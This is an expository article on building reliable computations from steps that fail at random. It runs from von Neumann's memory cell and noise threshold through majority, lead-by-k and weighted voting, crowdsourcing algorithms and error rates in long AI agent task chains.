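# Reliable computation from steps that fail at random

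## The problem: many steps, each of which may fail

Reliable computation from unreliable components is a branch of the theory of computing. It studies how to arrange the operations of a long computation so that the final result is almost always right, even though single operations occasionally fail at random. The mathematician John von Neumann founded the subject with five lectures at the California Institute of Technology, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He treated error as part of computing, as important to the design of a machine as its intended logic.

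The question arose with computers made of relays and vacuum tubes. It comes up again when people work through long calculations, when many copies of one agent divide up a deliberation, and when calls to a language model form a chain, each taking the previous output as its input.

In the basic model, a computation consists of *s* steps, each an elementary operation such as one action of a logic gate, one human judgement or one model call. Each step gives a wrong result with probability ε, the step error rate. The final result is wrong with probability δ, the output error, and whoever needs the result decides how large δ may be. The model also assumes that failures are independent, so one step's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Von Neumann took ε to be below one half without loss of generality, because a component that is wrong more than half the time can be used to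 compute the opposite function.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose that the output is right only if every step is right. Independent probabilities multiply, so

P(all *s* steps right) = (1 − ε)^*s* ≈ e^(−*s*ε).

When ε is small, the chance that no step goes wrong depends almost entirely on *s*ε, the expected number of wrong steps. With ε = 1% and *s* = 100, one step goes wrong on average, and the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Richard Hamming gave the same figure for strings of binary digits in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950). If each digit is wrong with probability *p* and the string is 1/*p* digits long, the string has no errors with probability about 1/e, or 0.3679.

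| Steps *s* | Success at ε = 1% | Success at ε = 0.1% | Largest ε for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 0.0051% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.0000051% |

A computation of a million steps with a 95% chance of success therefore needs a step error rate of about 5 in 100 million.

An error rate that looks excellent on a test of separate questions can be far too high for a long chain of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. They express the chance of a flawless run as the product of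 the probabilities of making the correct move at each step, given the correct position so far. If every step has the same error rate ε, the chance of completing *s* steps without an error is (1 − ε)^*s*. At ε = 1%, the first error comes at step 100 on average, and half of all runs fail by step 69.

Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, applied the same calculation to human errors in spreadsheets, counting only formulas that the spreadsheet's author wrote rather than copied. If a person gets each formula right 95% to 98% of the time, ten formulas have an 18% to 40% chance of containing at least one error. Panko calls an error almost certain with a hundred formulas. That is true at 95% accuracy, where the chance is 99.4%, but somewhat overstated at 98%, where it is 87%.

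There is a cruder estimate that designers use more often. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. For a chain of steps it gives

δ ≤ *s*ε.

The union bound does not require independence. For many independent steps, it is close to the exact chance of an error somewhere when *s*ε is small. At *s*ε = 0.1, the bound is 10% and the exact chance is about 9.5%. At *s*ε = 1, the exact chance is about 63%, but the bound is useless because every probability is at most 1. The bound also implies that the output error is at most δ if each step's error probability is at most δ/*s*.

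One of von Neumann's examples is a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which acts on average once every 5 microseconds. He wanted an average of eight hours between errors. In that time the tubes act 1.4 × 10^13 times, so each action may fail with a probability of at most about 7 × 10^−14. At that rate, an eight-hour job would finish without an error only 37% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require a failure probability about twenty times smaller.

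### Why uncorrected information becomes irrelevant

The decay formula gives the chance that no step has failed, but not how reliable the output is after a failure. Von Neumann made an observation about this that shaped the rest of the theory. His example is a memory cell, a single component whose output feeds back into its own input. After one pulse from outside, the cell should emit pulses forever. Each cycle is a step, and the cell errs in each one with probability ε.

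Let ρ_*s* be the probability that the cell is in the right state after *s* cycles. It is right after the next cycle if it was right and made no error, or if it was wrong and made one:

ρ_(*s*+1) = (1 − ε)ρ_*s* + ε(1 − ρ_*s*).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives ρ_(*s*+1) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(ρ_*s* − ½), and repeating this *s* times gives

ρ_*s* − ½ = (1 − 2ε)^*s* (ρ_0 − ½).

A cell that starts in the right state is still right after *s* cycles with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*. At ε = 1%, this probability is 91% after 10 cycles and 57% after 100. After 500 cycles, it differs from one half only in the fifth decimal place.

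The probability that the cell is right approaches one half, which is worse than approaching zero, because a reader could invert the output of a cell that was always wrong. At one half, both outputs are equally likely whether or not the original pulse came, so a reader learns nothing from the cell. Von Neumann called such output "irrelevant" rather than "incorrect." When the probability has fallen to 57%, a reader who initially thought both values equally likely already gets only slightly more than a hundredth of the one bit the cell once held. No later processing of the cell's output can recover the lost information. To keep the bit, a design must therefore correct it at intervals much shorter than 1/(2ε) cycles, which is 50 cycles at ε = 1%.

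### Kinds of error

A wrong step does not always produce a wrong output. After 100 cycles at ε = 1%, the memory cell has made at least one error with probability 63%, but it holds the wrong bit with probability only 43%, because an even number of errors cancels out. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the cause a fault, the deviation it produces in the system's state an error, and a deviation in what the user receives a failure. Many errors never become failures, because the system may overwrite the bad value before anything reads it, or redundancy in the design may absorb it. So 1 − (1 − ε)^*s* is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong output, and equals that probability only when every wrong step spoils the result.

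Errors also differ in whether they are detected. Hamming encountered the problem with two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Ground. Together, their 8,900 relays failed two or three times a day, or about once in two to three million operations. The machines checked themselves, so these failures stopped the work but did not corrupt the results. Because the computers ran unattended at night and over weekends, they often stood idle after a failure or went on to another problem with the first one unfinished. An undetected error does more damage because it invalidates every operation after it. Hamming contrasted this with a telephone exchange, where many calls follow more or less separate paths and a fault causes an occasional wrong number while everything else works.

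In the basic model all errors are silent, so a wrong step delivers its value just as a right one would. Silent errors are harder to deal with, and they seem to be the realistic case for human work. Panko (2016) concludes from research on spreadsheets that people are aware of very few of the errors they make, and that errors are extremely difficult to find afterwards. A device that raises an alarm can help, but it can also fail. Avižienis and colleagues list two ways this can happen, false alarms and missed failures.

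The cause of an error matters as much as its visibility. Random errors, such as those from a passing disturbance in a circuit, may affect a step on one occasion and not on the next. A systematic error recurs whenever the circumstances are the same. A flaw in a program can go unnoticed for years until a particular input triggers it, and it then produces the same wrong result every time the program runs on that input. The step's error rate may be small when averaged over all inputs, but on that input it is 100%. An adversary chooses the steps where errors will do the most harm, so a low average rate offers little protection. Avižienis and colleagues also describe what they call Byzantine failures, in which different users of one output receive different values. In the basic model, by contrast, a wrong gate sends the same wrong value to every gate that reads it.

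So the model covers little beyond silent, random, independent errors. Von Neumann described a more realistic assumption, in which malfunctions depend on the state of the network and on each other but have a probability of at most ε in any given state. He then worked with the simpler assumption. Later in the lectures he called a constant ε unrealistic, since a component may fail more often on some inputs than on others, or drift with age. The simplification does little harm for a plain chain. If each step fails with probability at most ε whatever happened before it, the chance that all *s* steps are right is still at least (1 − ε)^*s*. Dependence is a serious problem when a design relies on several copies of a step to correct one another, because an error common to all the copies leaves none of them right.

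### Whether the step error rate stays constant

One can count a relay's operations and failures, but it is less clear what a step is for an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task over many actions. Researchers have used the time a person would need for the task in place of *s*. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed results that the research organisation METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. If the chance of failure is constant, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's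 work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If the failure rate is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should also be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted the curve exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*) to METR's data. Here *t* is the length of the task, λ sets the scale, and *k* = 1 gives a constant failure rate. Hamilton found *k* near 0.6 for the AI agents and 0.37 for people. Values below 1 suggest that the longer an attempt has gone on, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

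That inference has a gap, which Ord's first paper mentioned in a footnote. If half the tasks in a pool have a constant error rate of 1% per step and the other half have a constant rate of 10%, the share of surviving attempts that fail at the next step still falls, from 5.5% at the start to 3.5% after ten steps and 1.1% after fifty. This happens because attempts at the harder tasks tend to fail sooner. Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that in a standard model of tasks that differ in difficulty, a curve of this kind with *k* below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises within each task, however precise the data.

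Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information if the attempts are independent. Zhao compares the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs both succeed. On METR's older set of tasks, the comparison is evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for all five frontier models, under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. On the newer set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even the clearer result, from the older set, could mean either that the failure rate rises during a task or that human time measures task difficulty only loosely.

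The Towers of Hanoi offer a cleaner test, because the steps are nearly identical and easy to count. Meyerson and colleagues report that leading models had a high success rate up to five or six disks, after which it fell to zero. If ε were constant, the decline would be more gradual. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate, which would go from 90% to 81%, then 66%, then 43%. The fall is probably steeper because, as they say, a model working alone has to carry a growing record of its earlier moves and becomes less reliable as the record lengthens. For a single long call, (1 − ε)^*s* with ε measured on short tasks therefore probably overestimates the success rate. The formula fits better when each step is a fresh call that receives only what it needs.

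### Budget and redundancy factor

When *s*ε is too large for the required δ, one can look for better components or use more steps. The budget is the total number of steps, calls or hours of work available. The redundancy factor is the number of steps in the reliable version of a computation divided by the number needed if no step ever failed. Someone with a budget of five million model calls and a task of one million steps can use a redundancy factor of up to five, whether they use the extra calls to repeat each step and take a majority vote or to check the results.

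Hamming used the same kind of ratio for codes, dividing the number of digits sent by the fewest that could carry the message. His seven-digit code, which has four information digits, corrects any single wrong digit at a ratio of 1.75. Computation is harder to make reliable than transmission because the extra steps can also fail. Above a certain error rate per step, called the noise threshold, no number of extra steps helps.

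Even below that threshold, reliability can require a lot of extra hardware. For the computer with 2,500 tubes, von Neumann assumed components with ε = 0.5%. Without correction, the machine would make an error every 0.4 microseconds on average. He calculated that averaging eight hours between errors would require replacing each line in the machine with a bundle of 14,000 lines. His construction uses three gates for every line in a bundle, so the redundancy factor is about 42,000. He considered this impractical with the components of 1952, though not necessarily unreasonable for something as finely built as a nervous system.

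## Repetition and majority vote

The most direct way to use extra computation to improve reliability is to run every step several times and keep the majority answer. The next step starts from that answer, so an outvoted error does not affect later steps. We assume for now that each step has two possible answers, that the copies fail independently, and that counting the votes never fails, although a voting gate built from the same parts as the other gates would sometimes fail too.

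### The error of a majority

With three copies, the majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail or if all three do. There are three ways to pick the two that fail, so

P(majority of three is wrong) = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If three copies of a step fail independently, each with probability ε, their majority vote is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. At ε = 1% this is 0.0298%, about 34 times lower than the error rate of a single copy. At ε = 10% it is 2.8%, less than four times lower. At ε = 50% voting has no effect on the error rate, and above that it raises it.

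Take a computation of 1,000 steps at ε = 1%. Voting on every step quickly raises its chance of success:

| Votes per step | Error per step after the vote | Success over 1,000 steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0298% | 74% | 3,000 |
| 5 | 0.00099% | 99.0% | 5,000 |
| 7 | 0.000034% | 99.97% | 7,000 |

Each extra pair of votes cuts a step's error by a factor of about 30 but raises the redundancy factor by only two.

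For any odd number *n* of votes, a short argument bounds the error. A particular pattern of *j* failures among the *n* copies has probability ε^*j*(1 − ε)^(*n*−*j*). If more than half the copies fail and ε is below one half, this is at most (ε(1 − ε))^(*n*/2). Exactly half of the 2^*n* possible patterns have a majority of failures, so

P(majority of *n* is wrong) ≤ ½ (4ε(1 − ε))^(*n*/2).

Because 4ε(1 − ε) is less than 1 unless ε = ½, the error falls exponentially in the number of votes. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses a simpler bound, exp(−2*n*(½ − ε)²), which follows from Hoeffding's inequality. This bound is very loose for reliable components. With seven votes at ε = 1%, it gives 3.5%, about 100,000 times the true error. But it shows that the number of votes needed grows as 1/(½ − ε)² when ε is near ½.

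By the union bound, a whole computation meets its target if each step fails with probability at most δ/*s*. Putting δ/*s* into the first bound and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ 2 ln(*s*/2δ) / ln(1/(4ε(1 − ε))).

So about log(*s*/δ) votes per step are enough, and the total number of votes is of order *s* log(*s*/δ), or *s* log *s* for a fixed δ. The method is practical because the votes needed per step grow only logarithmically with *s*. For a 95% chance of success at ε = 1%, exact calculation gives five votes per step for a thousand steps and nine for a million. A high step error rate increases the number of votes per step much more than a long computation does. At ε = 40%, even a thousand steps need about 370 votes each.

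### Repeating the whole run

Repeating the whole computation takes far more steps than voting on each step. In the example, about one run in 23,000 has no wrong step, so a 95% chance of at least one flawless run requires about 69,000 runs, or 69 million steps. Someone would also have to identify the flawless run among tens of thousands of others. Five votes per step give a 99% chance of success with 5,000 steps.

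Taking a majority vote among finished runs may not help. After 1,000 cycles at ε = 1%, von Neumann's memory cell is right with probability one half plus about 8 × 10^−10. It would take about 10^18 such cells for their majority to be right 95% of the time.

### Voting until one answer leads

If the first three of five votes agree, the other two cannot change the result. Stopping as soon as one answer has three votes therefore gives the same error rate as always taking all five, but needs only 3.03 votes on average when ε = 1%.

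Sampling until one answer is ahead of the other by *k* votes works better. Meyerson and colleagues used this rule in their million-step run of the Towers of Hanoi. Its success probability follows from the gambler's ruin problem.

Let *p* = 1 − ε be the chance that a vote is right. The lead of the right answer starts at zero, rises by one with probability *p* and falls by one with probability 1 − *p*. Voting stops when the lead reaches *k* or −*k*. This is the same as a gambler who starts with *k* coins, bets one coin at a time, and stops when he has either 2*k* coins or none. The problem is known as the gambler's ruin. Let *h*_*i* be his chance of reaching 2*k* when he has *i* coins. One bet later he has *i* + 1 or *i* − 1, so

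*h*_*i* = *p* *h*_(*i*+1) + (1 − *p*) *h*_(*i*−1), with *h*_0 = 0 and *h*_(2*k*) = 1.

Write *r* for (1 − *p*)/*p*. The solution, which the lecture slides *First Step Analysis* state for a general target, is *h*_*i* = (1 − *r*^*i*)/(1 − *r*^(2*k*)). At *i* = *k* the denominator factors into (1 − *r*^*k*)(1 + *r*^*k*), which leaves

P(right answer wins) = 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The formula can be derived more quickly by pairing sequences of votes. Take any sequence that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*, and pair it with the sequence in which every vote is switched, so the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to one.

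The formula also shows how slowly voting improves accuracy when the voters are weak. In an example from lecture notes at Columbia University, a share price rises by a dollar with probability 0.55 each day and otherwise falls by a dollar. The probability that it gains five dollars before losing five is 0.73. A lead-by-five vote among voters who are each right 55% of the time succeeds with the same probability, and takes about 23 votes on average.

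The expected number of votes follows from the average movement of the lead. Each vote moves it by 2*p* − 1 on average. When voting stops, the lead is *k* with probability *P* and −*k* with probability 1 − *P*, where *P* is the success probability just derived. Its average final value is therefore *k*(2*P* − 1), and

expected votes = *k*(2*P* − 1)/(2*p* − 1) ≈ *k*/(1 − 2ε),

where the approximation holds when *P* is close to 1. The recurrence for the expected number of bets in Meyer (2012), in *Gambler's Ruin*, has the same solution. In the 1,000-step example the rule gives:

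| Required lead *k* | Average votes per step | Error per step | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.0102% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 0.00010% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.0000010% | 99.999% |

With a lead of three, the rule uses about as many votes as a fixed majority of three, but 99.9% of computations succeed instead of 74%.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of *s*, so the total number of calls is again of order *s* log *s*. At ε = 1%, a million steps need a lead of four for a 95% chance of success. This takes about 4.1 million calls, which is within a limit of five million. The votes on one step don't depend on each other, so several can run at once. Meyerson and colleagues point out that the elapsed time can then grow only in proportion to *s*.

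The cost law can also be used to compare components. For the 1,000-step task, a component with ε = 10% needs a lead of five, or about 6.25 votes per step, while one with ε = 1% needs about 3.06 votes. The less reliable component is cheaper overall if it costs less than about half as much per call.

### The link to sequential testing

Statisticians faced the same problem in deciding how much data to collect before choosing between two hypotheses. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and stops sampling when this ratio passes an upper or a lower limit.

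Lead-by-*k* voting is a case of this test. If the two answers are equally plausible at the start, each vote for one answer multiplies its odds by (1 − ε)/ε, and each vote for the other divides them by the same factor, which is 99 when ε = 1%. Only the difference between the counts matters, so 3 to 0 and 10 to 7 are equally strong evidence, giving odds of about 970,000 to one. Voting until one answer leads by *k* is the same as voting until its odds reach ((1 − ε)/ε)^*k*.

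This connection shows that the rule is hard to improve on. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, derive precise bounds on the average saving in observations over a fixed sample size. They study the drift of a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates the running lead when each vote carries little information. Voters with ε = 40% are close to that case. For 95% success over 1,000 steps, such voters need a lead of 25, which takes 125 votes per step on average, about a third of the 370 required by a majority vote of fixed size.

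The saving is an average, and the rule sets no upper limit on the votes for a single step. A designer with a hard deadline may prefer to fix the number of votes, or to cap it and accept a slightly higher chance of error.

### How many steps to vote on at once

Copies of the computation could each run for a block of *m* steps between votes, rather than a single step. Meyerson and colleagues calculated how much computation this takes if two copies count as agreeing only when all *m* actions match.

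A sample of the block is entirely right with probability *p*^*m*. They compare it with one likely rival, a sample with a single wrong step, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*^(*m*−1). The ratio between the two is *p*/(1 − *p*) for every *m*, so in this model the formula for the success of a vote doesn't change. The trouble is that most samples of a long block match neither candidate. Only a fraction *p*^(*m*−1) of them count, and each sample costs *m* steps. The expected cost of the whole computation, in steps, is approximately

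*s* *k* / (*p*^(*m*−1)(2*p* − 1)),

which grows exponentially with *m*. For the 1,000-step example with a lead of three:

| Block length *m* | Expected total steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,060 |
| 10 | 3,350 |
| 100 | 8,280 |
| 500 | 461,000 |
| 1,000 | 70 million |

The growth is slow until *m* approaches 1/ε, here 100 steps, and very steep beyond it. Using blocks of ten steps takes only 9% more computation than using single steps, and might take less where every call has a fixed overhead. The formula leaves out two disadvantages of long blocks. A language model's error rate may rise during a long call, and a long block can go wrong in many ways, so the correct answer has to beat many wrong answers in the vote instead of one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their simplification favours large blocks.

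### More than two possible answers

With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if each voter is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Plurality voting picks the most common answer, even if that answer has no majority.

Suppose each vote on a step's answer is wrong 60% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each is chosen 10% of the time, and with enough votes the right answer, chosen 40% of the time, almost surely gets the most votes. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, that answer is chosen 60% of the time, and adding votes makes the wrong result more likely.

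Aksu gives a bound for this setting. If there are *M* possible answers, and the right one is at least θ more probable than each rival, a plurality vote over *n* samples is wrong with probability at most (*M* − 1)exp(−*n*θ²/2). In the six-way example θ is 0.3, so by this bound 260 votes are enough to reduce the error of a step to 0.005%, the level required for 95% success over 1,000 steps. A sharper bound uses the probabilities themselves. If the right answer has probability *a* and a rival has probability *b*, the chance that the rival gets at least as many votes as the right answer is at most (1 − (√*a* − √*b*)²)^*n*. In the example this is 0.9^*n*, and 111 votes are enough.

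With several possible answers, lead-by-*k* voting continues until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. Votes for other answers don't affect the contest between the right answer and one rival, so in the example each of these contests behaves like a two-way vote with *p* = 0.4/0.5 = 80%. A lead of nine is then enough and takes somewhat more than 30 votes on average. Meyerson and colleagues note that no closed formula is known for a vote among all the candidates. They use the two-way formula as a worst case, in which all errors give the same wrong answer.

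Plurality voting also requires deciding when two answers are the same. Puzzle moves can be compared exactly, but two paragraphs can express the same conclusion in different words. Meyerson and colleagues required exact matches and suggested that a classifier, possibly a language model, could group equivalent answers, but this grouping step could also fail.

### Voters of unequal quality

So far every voter has had the same error rate. Suppose instead that three voters are right 99%, 90% and 90% of the time. A simple majority of the three is wrong 1.18% of the time, while the best voter alone is wrong only 1% of the time.

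The remedy is to weight the votes. If voter *i* is right with probability *p*_*i*, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote for an answer multiplies its odds by *p*_*i*/(1 − *p*_*i*). For independent voters these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule gives each voter the weight

*w*_*i* = ln(*p*_*i*/(1 − *p*_*i*))

and chooses the answer with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes has a lower error. A voter who is right half the time gets weight zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that vote in reverse.

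In the example, the best voter has weight 4.60 and the other two have 2.20 each. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of 4.39, so they can never outvote the best one, and the weighted vote is wrong 1% of the time. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) works through the smallest such case, two unequal voters, where the best weighted vote always follows the better one. Adding a third 90% voter to the example gives the weaker voters a combined weight of 6.59, so they can outvote the best one when they all agree, and the error falls to 0.37%.

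For a larger committee, Berend and Kontorovich summarise the voters' quality in one number,

Φ = Σ (*p*_*i* − ½) ln(*p*_*i*/(1 − *p*_*i*)),

which they call the committee potential. They prove that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2), and they prove a lower bound that also depends only on Φ. The error is therefore small exactly when Φ is large. Hoeffding's inequality could not have shown this. If one voter is far better than the rest, that voter's weight dominates the calculation, and Hoeffding's bound stays well above zero even when the true error is almost nothing.

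All of this requires knowing the *p*_*i*. One can estimate them by giving each voter test questions with known answers, but the log-odds weights are unreliable with small samples. A voter who gets five out of five right would receive an infinite weight. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight *p̂*_*i* − ½, where *p̂*_*i* is the share of test questions that the voter got right. These weights stay bounded, but the vote can't take full advantage of a single outstanding voter. The log-odds weights become safe when the test is long enough to produce many errors as well as many right answers. For a voter with ε = 1%, that means well over a thousand questions.

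### Voters whose quality nobody has tested

Often no test questions exist, because nobody knows the right answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene devised a method for this case in 1979, to classify patients from the opinions of several clinicians. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) describes the method as a loop of two operations. The first estimates each clinician's error rates by comparing their opinions with a provisional set of answers. The second uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is. Both operations repeat until the results settle. A clinician who often disagrees with the others gradually loses influence.

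The method's result can depend heavily on the starting guess, and Karger and colleagues noted that nobody had proved how accurate it would be. The votes alone also leave an ambiguity that no method can remove, because reversing every answer and replacing every *p*_*i* by 1 − *p*_*i* leaves the votes exactly as probable. Choosing between the two explanations requires an assumption, usually that voters are right more often than wrong on average. Karger and colleagues mention the alternative of defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. The method then recovers the consensus, and an error that most voters share counts as correct.

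Their own paper asks how many answers per question one has to buy. They had in mind platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anonymous workers do small tasks for a few cents. Worker *j* answers each two-way question correctly with probability *p*_*j*, and *p*_*j* varies from worker to worker. One number describes the crowd,

*q* = the average of (2*p*_*j* − 1)².

The measure of worker quality is 1 if every worker is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. In the simplest example, a fraction *q* of the workers, the "hammers", are always right, and the rest, the "spammers", answer at random.

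This example shows why a plain majority vote is wasteful. Among *n* answers to a question, about *nq* come from hammers, while the spammers' answers produce a random imbalance of about √*n*. The hammers reliably decide the vote only if *nq* is well above √*n*, so *n* must be well above 1/*q*². Someone who knew which workers were hammers would need only one hammer's answer per question, and about 1/*q* answers usually include one. With 10% hammers and a target error of 1%, that person would need 38 answers per question, while a majority vote would need about 540.

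Karger and colleagues came close to the informed observer's result without knowing who the hammers were. They give each question to a fixed number of workers and each worker a fixed number of questions, with the pairings chosen at random. Their algorithm starts with random weights for the workers. It then estimates each answer from the weighted votes, and raises a worker's weight when that worker's votes agree with the current estimates. When it judges a worker on one question, it uses only that worker's votes on other questions, so that a vote can't vouch for itself. They prove that

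(32/*q*) ln(2/δ)

answers per question are enough for an average error of at most δ per question, provided that there are many questions and each worker answers at least 1 + 1/*q* of them. They also prove that for the worst crowd of a given quality, no method can manage with fewer than some constant times (1/*q*) ln(1/(2δ)). Majority voting needs of order (1/*q*²) ln(1/δ) in the worst case.

As the crowd gets worse, the number of answers the algorithm needs grows more slowly than the number majority voting needs. But the constant 32 is large, so with 10% hammers and δ = 1%, the guarantee requires about 1,700 answers per question, three times as many as the majority actually needs. With 1% hammers it requires about 17,000, against 54,000 for the majority. In practice the algorithm did better than its guarantee. Karger and colleagues asked 28 Mechanical Turk workers 50 questions about which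 of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated *q* at about 0.175, and their algorithm began to beat majority voting at around eight answers per question.

They also found that choosing later assignments based on earlier answers doesn't change how the required number of answers grows. This is consistent with the savings from lead-by-*k* voting, which are a constant factor and so don't affect the growth rate. The finding assumes that workers come once and can't be called back. A buyer who can recognise good workers can give them more of the work, which is why Karger and colleagues recommend a reputation system. The assumption suits an anonymous crowd better than language models, since one can call the same model repeatedly.

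The other condition behind the finding is that all questions are equally hard. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) removes this condition. In its model, some questions are ambiguous enough that even a perfect worker sometimes gives the less common answer. If *a* is the probability that a perfect worker answers yes, the clarity of a question is (2*a* − 1)², which is 1 for an obvious question and close to 0 for one that divides perfect workers almost evenly. A fixed plan has to give every question as many answers as the least clear one needs. The paper's adaptive scheme works in rounds, settling the questions whose votes clearly favor one answer and buying more answers only for the rest. The required budget then depends on the harmonic mean of the clarities instead of the lowest one.

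If half the questions have clarity 1 and half have clarity ¼, the harmonic mean of the clarity is 0.4. Up to constant factors, the adaptive scheme needs 2.5 times the budget that obvious questions would need, and a fixed plan needs four times that budget. If only 1% of the questions have clarity ¼ and the rest have clarity 1, the adaptive scheme needs 3% more than for obvious questions, while the fixed plan still needs four times as much.

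## When the voting step can also fail

A perfect vote among three copies of a step reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.03%. But if the gate that counts the votes also fails 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. Von Neumann pointed out that in every network that delivers its answer on one wire, a single gate produces the final value, so the output error δ can't be lower than that gate's error rate ε.

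A noisy vote is still useful in the middle of a long computation because it can keep errors from accumulating. It can hold the error rate near ε, whereas the error rate in the uncorrected memory cell climbed towards one half.

### How far a noisy vote can restore a signal

Suppose that three wires should all carry the same value, and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Most of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting gate passes on the majority value with probability 1 − ε and the opposite value with probability ε. Its output is therefore wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives von Neumann's map from the old error probability to the new one:

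η → ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

An operation that pulls partly corrupted copies back towards the right value is called restoration. To restore a signal repeatedly, a designer feeds the outputs of three such votes into another vote, and so on. Starting from wires that are wrong 30% of the time, the map gives:

| Rounds of voting | ε = 1% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
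| 1 | 22.2% | 27.3% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 24.6% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 22.2% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 18.3% | 40.0% |
| Limit | 1.03% | 14.6% | 50% |

The limits are fixed points of the map, meaning values of η that a further vote leaves unchanged. One half is always a fixed point. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation with the roots

η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

For ε below 1/6, both roots are real. The smaller one is close to ε when ε is small, and repeated voting moves every starting error below one half towards it. For ε of 1/6 or more, one half is the only fixed point between 0 and 1, so repeated voting destroys the signal however small the starting error.

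The number 1/6 comes from two opposing effects. When η is close to one half, a perfect vote among three multiplies the distance between η and one half by 3/2. Noise in the voting gate then multiplies that distance by 1 − 2ε. The distance grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which means ε < 1/6.

A result can be inaccurate even when the gate failure rate is below the threshold. With gates that fail 15% of the time, repeated voting preserves a bit, but each wire carrying it is wrong 31% of the time.

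### From storing a bit to computing with it

Repeated voting only preserves a value. A computing gate combines signals that may differ even when all of them are correct, and an error in any one of them can make its output wrong. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability at most η, the output may be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η. Each layer of computation therefore raises the probability of error, and restoration has to bring it back down.

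Von Neumann proved that this can work by alternating computation and voting. Suppose every output of the network built so far is wrong with probability at most η₁. The designer makes three copies of that network, takes a noisy vote on each set of three corresponding outputs, and feeds the results to the next layer of computing gates. If *f*(η₁) is the error probability after the vote, the next layer's outputs are wrong with probability at most ε + 3*f*(η₁). As long as this bound is no larger than η₁, the designer can repeat the construction for any number of layers.

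That condition has a useful solution only if ε is below about 0.73%. At that limit, the proof guarantees an output error of at most 6%, and with gates that fail 0.41% of the time, at most 2%. The limit is far below 1/6 because the proof allows only one round of voting per layer and assumes that errors in the computing gates' inputs add up in the worst way. Von Neumann didn't consider this limit fundamental, since more voting at each layer would raise it. But he did consider 1/6 fundamental for this method, because above that rate a vote doesn't improve a signal even under the best conditions.

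The construction needs too many gates to be practical. Each layer requires three copies of everything before it, so a computation with μ gates in succession from input to output (a logical depth of μ) needs about 3^μ gates. For μ = 160, which von Neumann thought an ordinary depth for a conventional calculation, this is about 2 × 10^76, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

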